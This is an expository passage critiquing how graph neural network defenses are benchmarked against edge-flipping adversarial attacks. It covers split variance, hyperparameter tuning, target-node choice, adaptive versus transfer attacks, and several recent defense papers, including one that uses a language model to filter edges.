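Even when a researcher attacks a defense with full knowledge of how it works, an unusual split, unusual target nodes or poor settings can make the score misleading. Ngo, Alom and colleagues measured several of these effects in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*. With the same attack and budget, changing the target nodes changed the result by up to 27 percentage points, and tuning the model changed it by up to 21.

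### Ten trainings on one attacked graph

The standard deviations printed for the released graphs usually come from ten trainings on one attacked graph. To see how much they leave out, write a score as

$$Y = \mu + G + T.$$

Here $\mu$ is the defense's average over all possible splits and runs of the attack, $G$ is the effect of the particular attacked graph, and $T$ is the randomness of training. Let $\sigma_G$ and $\sigma_T$ be the standard deviations of $G$ and $T$. If a researcher makes $m$ attacked graphs, each with its own split, and trains the defense $n$ times on each, the standard error of the overall mean is

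$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_G^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{mn}}.$$

The printed figure estimates only $\sigma_T$. The example below uses a $\sigma_T$ of 2 points, close to the 1.96 that Jin and colleagues reported for a GCN on the 25% Cora graph, and an invented $\sigma_G$ of 3 points. Every row uses ten training runs.

| Attacked graphs | Trainings on each | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.1 |
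| 2 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.1 |

With one graph, dividing 2 by $\sqrt{10}$ gives a standard error of 0.6, a fifth of the real one. More training runs on that graph can't bring the real standard error below 3.

The problem is smaller when two defenses are tested on the same graph, because an unusually hard split lowers both scores. The comparison then depends on how much the gap between the scores varies from graph to graph, which can't be estimated from a single graph either.

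Ngo and colleagues used five splits and trained each model three times per split, and some of their results varied widely. When Nettack flipped one link per target on Pubmed, two undefended models, GCN and GIN, misclassified almost the same share of targets on average (33.7% and 33.6%), but the standard deviation was 3.4 points for GCN and 22.8 for GIN. A test on one split could have made GIN look either very fragile or quite robust.

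### Tuning on the graph that supplies the score

Most defenses have adjustable settings, such as Jaccard-GCN's similarity threshold. In a poisoning test, it is fair to choose them by validation accuracy on the attacked graph, since a real defender would have that graph and the validation labels. The settings may differ between perturbation rates, as long as the defender can find them without knowing how many edges the attacker flipped. Choosing them by test accuracy or looking them up in a table by perturbation rate is unfair.

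Jin and colleagues tuned the defenses on validation labels and kept Pro-GNN's settings the same at every perturbation rate. But even when researchers tune on validation labels, they can overfit to the test set by checking test scores over months of developing a method. If they try many variants and publish the one with the best test score, part of its lead is luck.

This effect depends on the size of the test set. The released Cora split has about 2,000 test papers, so the measured accuracy of a model with a true accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 1 point. If researchers tried 50 equally good variants whose errors were independent, the highest score would be about 2.2 points above the true accuracy. But variants of one defense make many of the same mistakes, so the gap would be smaller.

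Overfitting to the flips could matter more. Every variant is tested on the same 1,267 flips at the 25% rate, so a design choice that happens to remove them will look like an improvement, even if it does nothing against a second run of Metattack. This can also happen across papers if each new defense has to beat the last one on the same file.

Researchers could measure overfitting to the released graphs by running the same attack on new splits and re-testing the published defenses with their original code and tuning rules. If the defenses developed on the released graphs lost more accuracy than the older ones, that would be a sign of overfitting. In Li and colleagues' re-test for the STABLE paper, Pro-GNN lost 9 points of accuracy on a new attacked graph, while the older Jaccard-GCN gained accuracy. But overfitting to the old graph can't explain why Jaccard-GCN improved so much. The tests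 must have differed in other ways too, so Pro-GNN's drop does not measure overfitting.

### A larger test with tuned models

Ngo and colleagues designed their study to avoid several of these faults. It covers four citation networks (Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and the larger ogbn-arxiv) and two networks of Wikipedia pages (Chameleon and Squirrel). The Wikipedia networks are heterophilic, meaning linked pages often belong to different classes.

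For each split, they did the following:

1. Try many combinations of settings for the model and keep the one with the best validation accuracy on the clean graph.
2. Train the model and choose 50 test nodes that it classifies correctly.
3. Attack each of those nodes separately, with one to five edge flips.
4. For evasion, apply the trained model to the changed graph. For poisoning, train it again on the changed graph.
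5. Record the share of targets that the model now misclassifies.

With five splits and three trainings per split, each published rate is based on 750 attacked targets.

The abstract mentions seven attacks and eight defenses. The tables have six published attacks, a simple baseline attack and nine defenses. The study's total of more than 453,000 experiments also needs some explanation, because nearly four-fifths of them were trainings to choose settings, not attacks. (The rows of the paper's breakdown add up to about 433,000.)

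The tuning was uneven, with 4,374 combinations of settings for GRAND and six for Jaccard-GCN. Tuning on the clean graph is also unrealistic for the poisoning tests, because a real defender would never have that graph. It could put some defenses at a disadvantage, too. A strict filter deletes genuine links and lowers clean accuracy, so tuning on the clean graph tends to select a weak filter. Mujkanovic and colleagues had instead tuned for robustness while holding clean accuracy constant.

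### Well-connected targets

Many earlier studies followed the Nettack paper in choosing some target nodes by how confidently the model classified them and others at random. Ngo and colleagues used ten nodes with the most links, ten with the fewest, ten with the widest classification margin, ten with the narrowest and ten chosen at random. The most connected nodes were very hard to attack even without a defense, with misclassification rates between 5% and 28% under poisoning.

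The table gives the average misclassification rates of four undefended models under three evasion attacks, grouped by the target node's number of links. The attacks are Nettack, PR-BCD and FGA, which flips the edge with the most promising gradient.

| Links | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 79% | 71% |
| 5 | 61% | 47% |
| 10 | 31% | 35% |
| 12 | 47% | 19% |
| 14 | 6% | 0% |

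The rate doesn't fall steadily, and the figures for well-connected papers have large standard deviations, but the overall trend is clear. It also held when the attacker changed features instead of links. Those attacks succeeded on 95% of the poorly connected targets and 12% of the well-connected ones.

Adding the two groups chosen by number of links lowered the average misclassification rate by 9.8 points, although one of those groups was the easiest to attack. The drop was about 7 points on Cora and Citeseer and 15 on Pubmed. The largest drop was 26.9 points, for a PGD attack with three flips on a GCN on Pubmed.

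Every target in the released Nettack graphs has more than 10 links, but only about 12% of Pubmed's test nodes have that many. A high score on these graphs is therefore weak evidence that a defense protects typical papers in a citation graph, since those papers have far fewer links and are much easier to attack.

The budget also matters. Ngo and colleagues allowed at most five flips per target, however many links it had, so the attack was proportionally weaker on well-connected targets. The difference might be smaller if the budget grew with the number of links, as in the original Nettack experiments. The example code that the Pro-GNN maintainer posted for Gmrylbx also sets the budget to the target's number of links, but the released graphs stop at five flips.

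The 50 targets aren't a representative sample of Cora's test set. The ten most connected papers make up 20% of the targets but only about 0.5% of the test set, so the rates for each kind of node are more informative than their average.

### Tuned and fixed models

To measure the effect of tuning, Ngo and colleagues repeated the attacks on undefended models with fixed settings. The misclassification rates differed from those of the tuned models by 5.2 points on average, in either direction.

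Two results show how large the difference could be. Both come from poisoning attacks with five flips.

- SGA, an attack that considers only the part of the graph near the target, fooled the tuned GIN on 69% of the Cora targets and the fixed one on 49%.
- Nettack fooled the tuned GraphSAGE, another undefended model, on 42% of the Pubmed targets and the fixed one on 61%.

Tuning also changed how the attacks ranked. The simple baseline attack had an average rank of 6.9 out of 7 against the tuned GraphSAGE under poisoning, but its rank would have been about 3.7 against the untuned version. A researcher who skipped tuning might have concluded that the baseline was as good as a typical published attack.

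These comparisons cover only undefended models, so they don't show how much tuning changes a defense's score. They also don't test different methods for choosing random starting weights. Ngo and colleagues kept each model's usual method, although they cite earlier work that found this choice can affect robustness.

### A baseline attack that needs no surrogate

The simple attack is called L1D-RND. For each flip, the attacker tosses a coin to decide whether to add or remove a link. To add one, the attacker draws a random sample of nodes not linked to the target and picks the one with the most links. To remove one, the attacker samples the target's original neighbors and picks the one with the largest sum of its own and its neighbors' features. The attacker doesn't train a surrogate or calculate gradients.

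Ngo and colleagues report that L1D-RND was the best attack in 19 of 45 defended evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings on the three smaller citation networks. Those 45 settings cover only three of the nine defenses, and Ngo and colleagues don't say which three. According to the detailed tables, 13 of the 19 evasion wins must be against GRAND. Across all nine defenses, L1D-RND came first in fewer than a quarter of the evasion settings.

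Its success against GRAND is still striking. The table gives misclassification rates for evasion on Cora.

| Flips | GCN, Nettack | GCN, L1D-RND | GRAND, Nettack | GRAND, L1D-RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6% | 13.2% | 12.7% | 34.1% |
| 2 | 49.6% | 22.5% | 30.0% | 63.5% |
| 5 | 63.7% | 32.1% | 51.7% | 72.0% |

GRAND looks more robust than the GCN under Nettack but much less robust under L1D-RND. A likely reason is that attacks computed on a GCN tend to link the target to poorly connected nodes, while L1D-RND links it to well-connected ones. GRAND spreads features over several steps, so a link to a well-connected node may bring in features from a large part of the graph. Ngo and colleagues found that a version of L1D-RND that only adds links was often stronger than the full version, which fits this explanation.

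In these results, even a partly random attack was enough to show that the transfer test with Nettack overstates GRAND's robustness to two flips by at least 33 points on these targets.

### Why GNNGuard came first

Ngo and colleagues rated GNNGuard the most effective defense on the citation networks. Its misclassification rate under one flip averaged 5.0% for evasion and 5.9% for poisoning across three datasets and all seven attacks.

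An average over attacks is a poor measure of robustness, because an attacker will choose the attack that works best. The next table gives the average and worst results for eight of the defenses, calculated from the rates for evasion on Cora with five flips. GCORN and NoisyGNN are newer defenses.

| Defense | Average over seven attacks | Most harmful attack |
|---|---|---|
| GNNGuard | 22.2% | 25.1% |
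| RUNG | 33.3% | 42.7% |
| GCORN | 36.5% | 47.2% |
| GRAND | 38.4% | 72.0% |
| Elastic GNN | 46.8% | 54.8% |
| Jaccard-GCN | 49.9% | 56.3% |
| NoisyGNN | 50.9% | 69.1% |
| RGCN | 58.1% | 64.9% |

GRAND falls from fourth place to last. GNNGuard stays first by a wide margin, but none of these attacks was designed against it. Six used an undefended surrogate, and L1D-RND used no surrogate. Hou and colleagues' adaptive attack made GNNGuard misclassify 86% of the targets when the budget equaled the target's number of links. The two tests used different targets and budgets, but the gap is too large for GNNGuard's first place to count as evidence of worst-case robustness.

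The Chameleon results show a problem with the measure itself. GNNGuard had a misclassification rate of exactly zero under every attack and budget because, as Ngo and colleagues explain, it deleted all the edges in that graph, which made it a features-only model.

Every target is a node that the model classified correctly before the attack, so the misclassification rate doesn't depend on how many nodes the model got wrong before it. Suppose one model classifies 80 of 100 nodes correctly and misclassifies a quarter of those under attack, while another classifies 50 correctly and still gets all 50 right under attack. The second model has a perfect score but makes 50 correct predictions, compared with 60 for the first. Accuracy over all nodes and a features-only baseline, such as an MLP, would show this, but the study didn't test an MLP.

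Some of the other results look like errors or side effects. On Squirrel, GNNGuard's misclassification rate was 35.73% under four attacks at all five budgets, for both evasion and poisoning. If the flips were causing those mistakes, the rate should have risen with more flips. On Pubmed, NoisyGNN's rate was zero under FGA and PGD at every budget but 60.5% under Nettack with five flips. FGA and PGD may have failed to run properly there.

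### When an adaptive attack does worse

Ngo and colleagues left out attacks built around a defense's core mechanism to represent a practical setting in which the attacker doesn't know the defense. They found that adaptive PR-BCD differs only marginally from the transferred version, but they compared the two on only two defended models, Elastic GNN and RGCN, and not on GNNGuard.

The rates for evasion on Cora show why this is weak evidence against the 2022 re-tests by Mujkanovic and colleagues. (One table caption swaps the names of the two versions, but the numbers match the transferred attack in the other tables.)

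| Flips | Elastic GNN, transferred | Elastic GNN, adaptive | RGCN, transferred | RGCN, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.7% | 24.8% | 32.4% | 27.7% |
| 2 | 32.0% | 30.7% | 58.0% | 49.3% |
| 3 | 41.6% | 37.9% | 62.0% | 56.1% |
| 4 | 44.8% | 45.5% | 64.7% | 60.5% |
| 5 | 50.4% | 50.1% | 64.9% | 62.9% |

Against RGCN, the adaptive attack did worse than the transferred one at every budget, so its direct search must have missed better flips. An attacker with access to the defended model could also try the transferred flips and keep whichever set worked better, so a properly run adaptive attack should never do worse.

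One possible reason is that RGCN's calculations are unstable, which Mujkanovic and colleagues had to work around. If Ngo and colleagues ran PR-BCD on the unmodified model, the attack may have had similar trouble, so the two studies are compatible.

### Remembering the clean graph

Evasion tests have another weakness in the usual transductive set-up. The model could in principle store the clean graph it was trained on and ignore whatever graph it receives later:

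$$f_{\text{memory}}(\tilde A, X) = f_\theta(A, X) \quad \text{for every } \tilde A \in \Phi(A).$$

Such a model would have perfect robustness, since its accuracy would be the same on every changed graph. Akhondzadeh and colleagues credit this observation to Gosch and others, who also showed in 2023 that adversarial training and self-training can create a false sense of robustness in this set-up. Self-training uses the model's own predictions on unlabeled nodes as extra training labels.

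In the four-paper example, a model that had stored the original links would ignore the new link between papers 1 and 3 and still classify paper 1 correctly. But it would have no stored links for a newly published fifth paper, so it would have to use the links it received, including any from an attacker.

A real defense can have this problem without storing the graph this literally. A model may fit its training nodes so closely that their links hardly affect its predictions, which makes those nodes look safer than new ones would be.

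The evasion tests by Ngo and colleagues use the transductive set-up, so they have this weakness. RUNG's results under one flip could be a sign of it. Its average misclassification rate was much lower for evasion than for poisoning on Squirrel (1.7% against 13.6%) and Chameleon (1.3% against 12.3%). On Cora, the rates were nearly equal, at 18.6% for evasion and 18.8% for poisoning.

Retraining could also explain the gap. Even a harmless link flip slightly changes the trained weights, which can push a borderline node into the wrong class. A fifth of the targets were chosen because they had the narrowest margins. To separate the two explanations, researchers could flip a random link far from the target, retrain the model and count how many predictions change.

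In their inductive tests, Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained on one part of the graph, then added new nodes and links for validation and testing. They also required every edge flip to involve at least one node under attack, because a model could still memorize the original links between two training nodes and undo changes to them.

The attack did much more damage to an undefended GCN in the inductive test than in the transductive one. But the model also had different amounts of the graph to learn from in the two tests, so memorization may account for only part of the difference.

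A defense can't benefit from memorizing the clean graph when it is tested on the released graphs, because they test poisoning and the defense is trained only on the attacked version.

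## What defense papers test now

In 2022, Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 published defenses and named only two whose papers included a test against an attack designed for the defense, SVD-GCN and Soft-Median-GDC. Some later papers do better, and a few include such an attack in their main text. But most still present results on transfer attacks first, and in one recent paper many of the baseline scores match those in the 2020 Pro-GNN paper.

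### The 49 defenses

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted the defenses by what they change.

| What the defense changes | Papers | Re-tested with adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The graph | 11 | Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, Pro-GNN |
| The training | 20 | GRAND |
| The model's architecture | 18 | GNNGuard, RGCN, Soft-Median-GDC |

The study examined the largest group of defenses least, partly because it left out adversarial training and similar methods, which make up half of that group. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* later used the same categories to choose its defenses and left out the same methods.

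Readers often couldn't tell what a paper had tested. Transfer attacks were so routine that many papers didn't mention the transfer, and some didn't make clear whether they tested poisoning or evasion. Others said only that they used PGD. That could mean an attack on the defended model, but Mujkanovic and colleagues concluded that these papers had almost certainly attacked an ordinary GCN and transferred the result.

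### Six papers from 2023 to 2026

Three of the six papers compared below have not come up earlier in this report. *RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds artificial nodes to an attacked graph before training. *KCES* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2025) scores every edge by its effect on a measure of complexity and deletes the highest-scoring edges. *Can Large Language Models Improve the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (2024) introduces LLM4RGNN, which uses a language model to rate the edges.

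| Defense | Main tests | Attack designed for this defense |
|---|---|---|
| RUNG (2023) | Transfer attacks and attacks on each defended model | Main text |
| Eliasof and colleagues' defense (2023) | Older benchmarks and the 2022 unit-test graphs | None |
| LLM4RGNN (2024) | Metattack and Nettack | Main text, on one dataset |
| KCES (2025) | Five attacks run with DeepRobust's code | None |
| GPromptShield (2025) | Four standard attacks and some unit-test graphs | None |
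| RGDM (2026) | Metattack, Nettack and the topology attack | Main text and appendix |

These six papers are a convenience sample, and half of them are from the last two years. They show the range of current practice. Three of the six include an adaptive attack, but that fraction is not an estimate of how many defense papers now do.

Other recent papers also rely heavily on standard attacks. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) tests its defense, ProGAP, under Metattack and two other attacks, with up to 50% of the edges changed. ProGAP came first in 22 of 28 attacked settings. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) reports that GCORN came first in 8 of 12 tests with Metattack, DICE and PGD at a 10% budget. Counting wins is a poor measure of worst-case robustness, because a defense can win most comparisons and still fail badly against one attack. Raising the budget to 50%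 doesn't solve this if the defense already removes the kind of edge changes that the larger budget allows.

### RGDM and the 2020 scores

RGDM leaves the attacker's edges in place. Wang and colleagues train a diffusion model on the attacked graph. Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into realistic data, and this one also learns to ignore edges that seem unreliable. They use it to create extra labeled nodes with links to the real ones, then train the classifier on the attacked graph plus the new nodes.

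On Citeseer, a 25% attack makes 917 flips in a graph of 3,668 edges. RGDM adds 785 edges, which lowers the ratio of flips to edges to 20.6% (917/4,453). Wang and colleagues point out that all 917 flips remain and the ratio falls only because the graph has more edges.

Their main tables follow the attack settings of the Pro-GNN paper, and many of the baseline scores also appear to come from it. For GCN, RGCN, SVD-GCN and Pro-GNN on Cora, at six attack rates from 0 to 25%, all 24 scores match the 2020 scores when rounded to one decimal. The GCN's 47.53% at the 25% rate matches to two decimals, although its standard deviation is 1.91 instead of 1.96. The GCN's 56.94% on Citeseer matches too. Retraining the models, even on the same attacked graph, would probably have changed some of these numbers.

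Reusing old scores is fair if the new method is tested on the same attacked graph and split. Wang and colleagues' detailed description of their attack settings doesn't mention the released files, so readers can't be sure that the graph and split are the same.

They also report a separate evaluation in which they trained each classifier with and without RGDM on the same attacked graphs, using 10 attack seeds. This is a better design than training 10 times on one graph. However, all 18 average gains listed for GCN and Pro-GNN match the differences in the main table to a tenth of a point. Ten newly attacked graphs would be unlikely to reproduce every gain so closely.

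The comparison lacks a features-only baseline, so the table adds the one from the Pro-GNN paper. This assumes the splits are the same. The table shows percentage accuracy under Metattack at the 25% rate. SG-GSR is a newer defense that Wang and colleagues also combined with RGDM.

| Dataset | GCN | GCN + RGDM | Features only | SG-GSR | SG-GSR + RGDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 47.5 | 61.4 | 62.1 | 77.8 | 79.1 |
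| Citeseer | 56.9 | 62.8 | 63.8 | 72.7 | 75.3 |
| Pubmed | 75.5 | 81.5 | 84.1 | 87.2 | 88.6 |

RGDM raises the GCN's accuracy on Cora by 13.9 points, but the GCN is still slightly less accurate than a model that ignores the citations. The same is true on the other two networks. RGDM combined with SG-GSR is well above that baseline, but most of the lead comes from SG-GSR. Wang and colleagues say SG-GSR is the relevant comparison and call their gains over it modest.

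### How demanding RGDM's adaptive attacks are

Wang and colleagues also tested two attacks that take RGDM into account. In the first, the attacker runs Metattack on the augmented graph, after RGDM has added its nodes, and can change links to the new nodes as well as the old ones. The attacker makes as many flips as in the 25% attack on the original graph. In the second, the attacker also uses gradients that pass through the generator's edge selection. Each cell gives SG-GSR's accuracy without and with RGDM.

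| Dataset | Standard Metattack | Attack on the augmented graph | Attack through edge selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77.8 / 79.1 | 74.8 / 77.8 | 74.5 / 76.9 |
| Citeseer | 72.7 / 75.3 | 69.5 / 73.4 | 69.2 / 72.4 |
| Polblogs | 87.8 / 88.8 | 84.7 / 87.6 | 84.4 / 86.6 |
| Pubmed | 87.2 / 88.6 | 84.9 / 87.2 | 84.6 / 86.3 |

These attacks pass a basic check, since the first does more damage than the standard attack on every dataset and the second does more than the first. RGDM keeps a lead of 1.7 to 3.2 points even under the second attack. Wang and colleagues add that the tests "do not establish immunity to arbitrary adaptive attacks".

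The main weakness of the adaptive tests is that the attacker acts after the generator has produced its nodes, so it cannot choose flips that would make the generator produce misleading ones. In the standard test, the generator learns from a graph that the attacker has already changed. The generator's training data is an obvious target for a poisoning attacker, whereas changing the augmented graph would require access to the defender's system between two steps of the defense.

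The first attack also hurt plain SG-GSR more than SG-GSR with RGDM, the combination it was designed for. On Cora, accuracy fell by 3.0 points without RGDM and 1.3 with it, and the pattern is the same on the other datasets. RGDM may offer some protection, or the attack may be poorly suited to its target. It's hard to tell because the description of the test leaves out which attacked graph plain SG-GSR was trained on.

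Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend transferring flips from related models, trying an attack that needs no gradients, repairing unstable gradients, and tuning the attack itself. They found, for example, that Metattack could be weaker with Adam, a popular training algorithm, than with plain gradient descent. Both of RGDM's adaptive tests are versions of Metattack, so they cover only a small part of these recommendations.

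A complete attack on the generator would take a lot of computation. Training its autoencoder, the part that learns to encode and rebuild the graph, took 153 minutes on Pubmed. Retraining it for each of the 11,084 flips in a 25% attack would take more than three years on the same hardware. A practical attacker would have to either retrain it only occasionally or replace it with something faster, much as Mujkanovic and colleagues dropped the slowest part of Pro-GNN during their search.

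### GPromptShield and attacks on other defenses

*GPromptShield* defends models that engineers train once and then adapt to new tasks. To adapt a model, they keep its weights fixed and learn small vectors, called prompts, to add to the nodes' features. One version of the defense adds special prompts to nodes that look suspicious, such as those that have few links or differ from their neighbors. The other version trains an MLP without the edges and uses its most confident predictions as extra labels.

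The GPromptShield abstract lists adaptive attacks among the tests. The attacked graphs come from the unit test released by Mujkanovic and colleagues, a collection of about 2,700 graphs, and were computed against SVD-GCN, GRAND, GNNGuard and Jaccard-GCN, not GPromptShield. The paper defines an adaptive attacker as one with full knowledge of the defender's model, so by its own definition these are transfer attacks rather than adaptive ones. It also leaves out the graphs computed against Pro-GNN, which Mujkanovic and colleagues had found to transfer especially well.

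With five labeled nodes per topic and one type of pretraining, the MLP-based version scored lower on Cora-ML under Metattack (57.9%) than on any of the borrowed graphs (at least 63%). This is partly because Metattack changed 25% of the edges, while the unit test changes at most 15%. Still, a graph altered specifically to defeat one defense can be fairly harmless to another.

The MLP that supplies the extra labels would have been a useful baseline, but the tables of results under attack don't include it.

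The paper's theorem doesn't make up for the missing attack. It is meant to show that, in a simplified model, some set of prompts would exactly cancel the attacker's changes. But the proof inverts a matrix with one row per node and one column per prompt, which requires as many prompts as nodes. Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes, and the method uses only a few prompts.

### KCES and a score that attackers can compute

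Jia and colleagues argue that earlier filters rely on rules of thumb, such as shared words, and tried to replace them with a score based on theory. They first group the nodes by clustering and treat the groups as labels, $y$. They then calculate

$$\mathrm{GKC} = \frac{2\,y^\top H^{-1} y}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of nodes and $H$ measures how similar each pair of nodes is after averaging features over neighbors. GKC tends to be high when similar nodes have different labels. The score of an edge is the absolute change in GKC when that edge is removed, and KCES deletes a fixed share of the edges, starting with the highest scores.

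The KCES experiments used Metattack, Nettack, DICE, random changes and a gradient-based attack called MINMAX, all applied before the defense. On Cora with 25% of the edges changed by Metattack, a GCN scored 53.1% and KCES scored 83.0%, almost the same as on the clean graph. *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* (2026), a later version of the work, adds newer baselines but keeps the same kinds of attack.

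Jia and colleagues describe the score as independent of specific attack strategies. Calculating the score requires no examples of attacks, but an attacker can still calculate it, because it needs only the graph, the features and a standard clustering method. An attacker who knew about KCES could therefore avoid high-scoring flips, just as an attacker can avoid pairs of papers that Jaccard-GCN would separate.

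Deleting a fixed share of edges makes this worse for the defender. Suppose an attacker adds 1,267 edges to Cora's 5,069 and all of them get low scores. With a 25% pruning rate, which Jia and colleagues used for Cora in one experiment, KCES would delete 1,584 genuine edges, or 31% of the original graph. It is unclear whether 1,267 harmful edges with low scores exist, and an adaptive attack would have helped find out.

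The theory provides less support for the filter than it seems to. The paper's bound on the test error after deleting an edge is

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{GKC}} + \sqrt{\text{score of the deleted edge}} + \text{a small term}.$$

This is larger for a high-scoring edge than for a low-scoring one, so it gives no reason to delete the high-scoring edge. The absolute value also hides whether GKC rose or fell. If removing one edge lowers GKC from 5.0 to 4.6 and removing another raises it to 5.4, both edges score 0.4.

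The better evidence comes from experiments on graphs attacked with Metattack. Deleting high-scoring edges kept accuracy steady or improved it, while deleting low-scoring edges usually reduced it. But these experiments again test the filter only against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

A features-only baseline would also help on Pubmed. In one experiment, Jia and colleagues deleted 75% of the graph's edges, and KCES scored 86.5% under Metattack, only 2.4 points above the features-only score in the Pro-GNN paper.

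### Language models as edge filters

LLM4RGNN uses a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, an open language model, to rate each edge from 1 to 6. It deletes edges rated below 4 and adds edges that it classifies as important.

The paper's adaptive test targets this filter. The attacker has the same language model and uses only edges that the model rates 4 or higher. On Pubmed, with 5% and 10% of the edges changed, LLM4RGNN still improved the accuracy of several models. According to the paper, this is because the edges that pass the filter do less harm, and the edges that LLM4RGNN adds offset some of the remaining harm.

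This is close to the attack that Mujkanovic and colleagues used on Jaccard-GCN, and it resolves a question that the KCES tests do not. It is also computationally feasible, because the attacker needs ratings only for the flips that the search proposes, not for all 194 million pairs of papers in Pubmed. However, the test covers only one dataset and budgets well below the 20% used elsewhere in the paper, and the attacker does not try to influence which edges the defense adds.

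*Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) describes a simpler filter. The filter uses a language model to turn each node's text into a list of numbers, then deletes edges between nodes whose lists differ too much. In some tests, models trained with the filter were more accurate than models trained on the clean graph. The numbers capture more meaning than a count of shared words, so an attacker may find fewer harmful edges that pass. But the rule has the same form as Jaccard-GCN's, and an attacker with the same language model could check edges against it before adding them.

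### Cheaper tools and old habits

Attacking a defended model takes less programming than it did in 2020. Mujkanovic and colleagues released their code and settings along with the unit-test graphs. PyTorch Geometric now includes the PR-BCD attack, which takes the target model as an input.

Testing some defenses takes more than a ready-made attack. The clustering and pruning in KCES and the language model's ratings in LLM4RGNN block the attack's gradients, so an attacker has to add a rule or search without gradients. Some newer defenses also have more parts to get past. *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (2026), for example, describes a separately trained model that cleans the graph in several rounds.

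Convention is the clearest reason these authors give for keeping the older kind of test. Wang and colleagues call attacking first and defending afterwards "widely adopted", but acknowledge that it may not reflect an attacker who knows the defense. They also cite earlier papers for their choice of datasets and attack settings.

Scores with the same label don't always come from the same test, so comparability is not a good reason to keep testing on fixed, pre-attacked graphs. The table shows the accuracy of an undefended GCN under what each paper calls Metattack at a 25% rate.

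| Dataset | Pro-GNN paper (2020) | RGDM paper (2026) | KCES paper (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 47.5 | 47.5 | 53.1 |
| Citeseer | 56.9 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Polblogs | 49.2 | 49.2 | 63.1 |
| Pubmed | 75.5 | 75.5 | 46.1 |

On Pubmed, the KCES score is 29 points lower than the other two. One possible cause is that Jin and colleagues used an approximate version of Metattack on that dataset. The order of the defenses also differs. On Cora, Jia and colleagues measured a higher score for Jaccard-GCN (75.3%) than for Pro-GNN (63.4%). This order matches the re-test in the STABLE paper and is the reverse of the 2020 result.

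Reviewers' expectations may also contribute, although none of these authors mentions them. The RGDM paper includes the standard checklist of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Its 16 questions cover topics such as error bars, computing resources and access to code, but not whether researchers tried to break their own defense.
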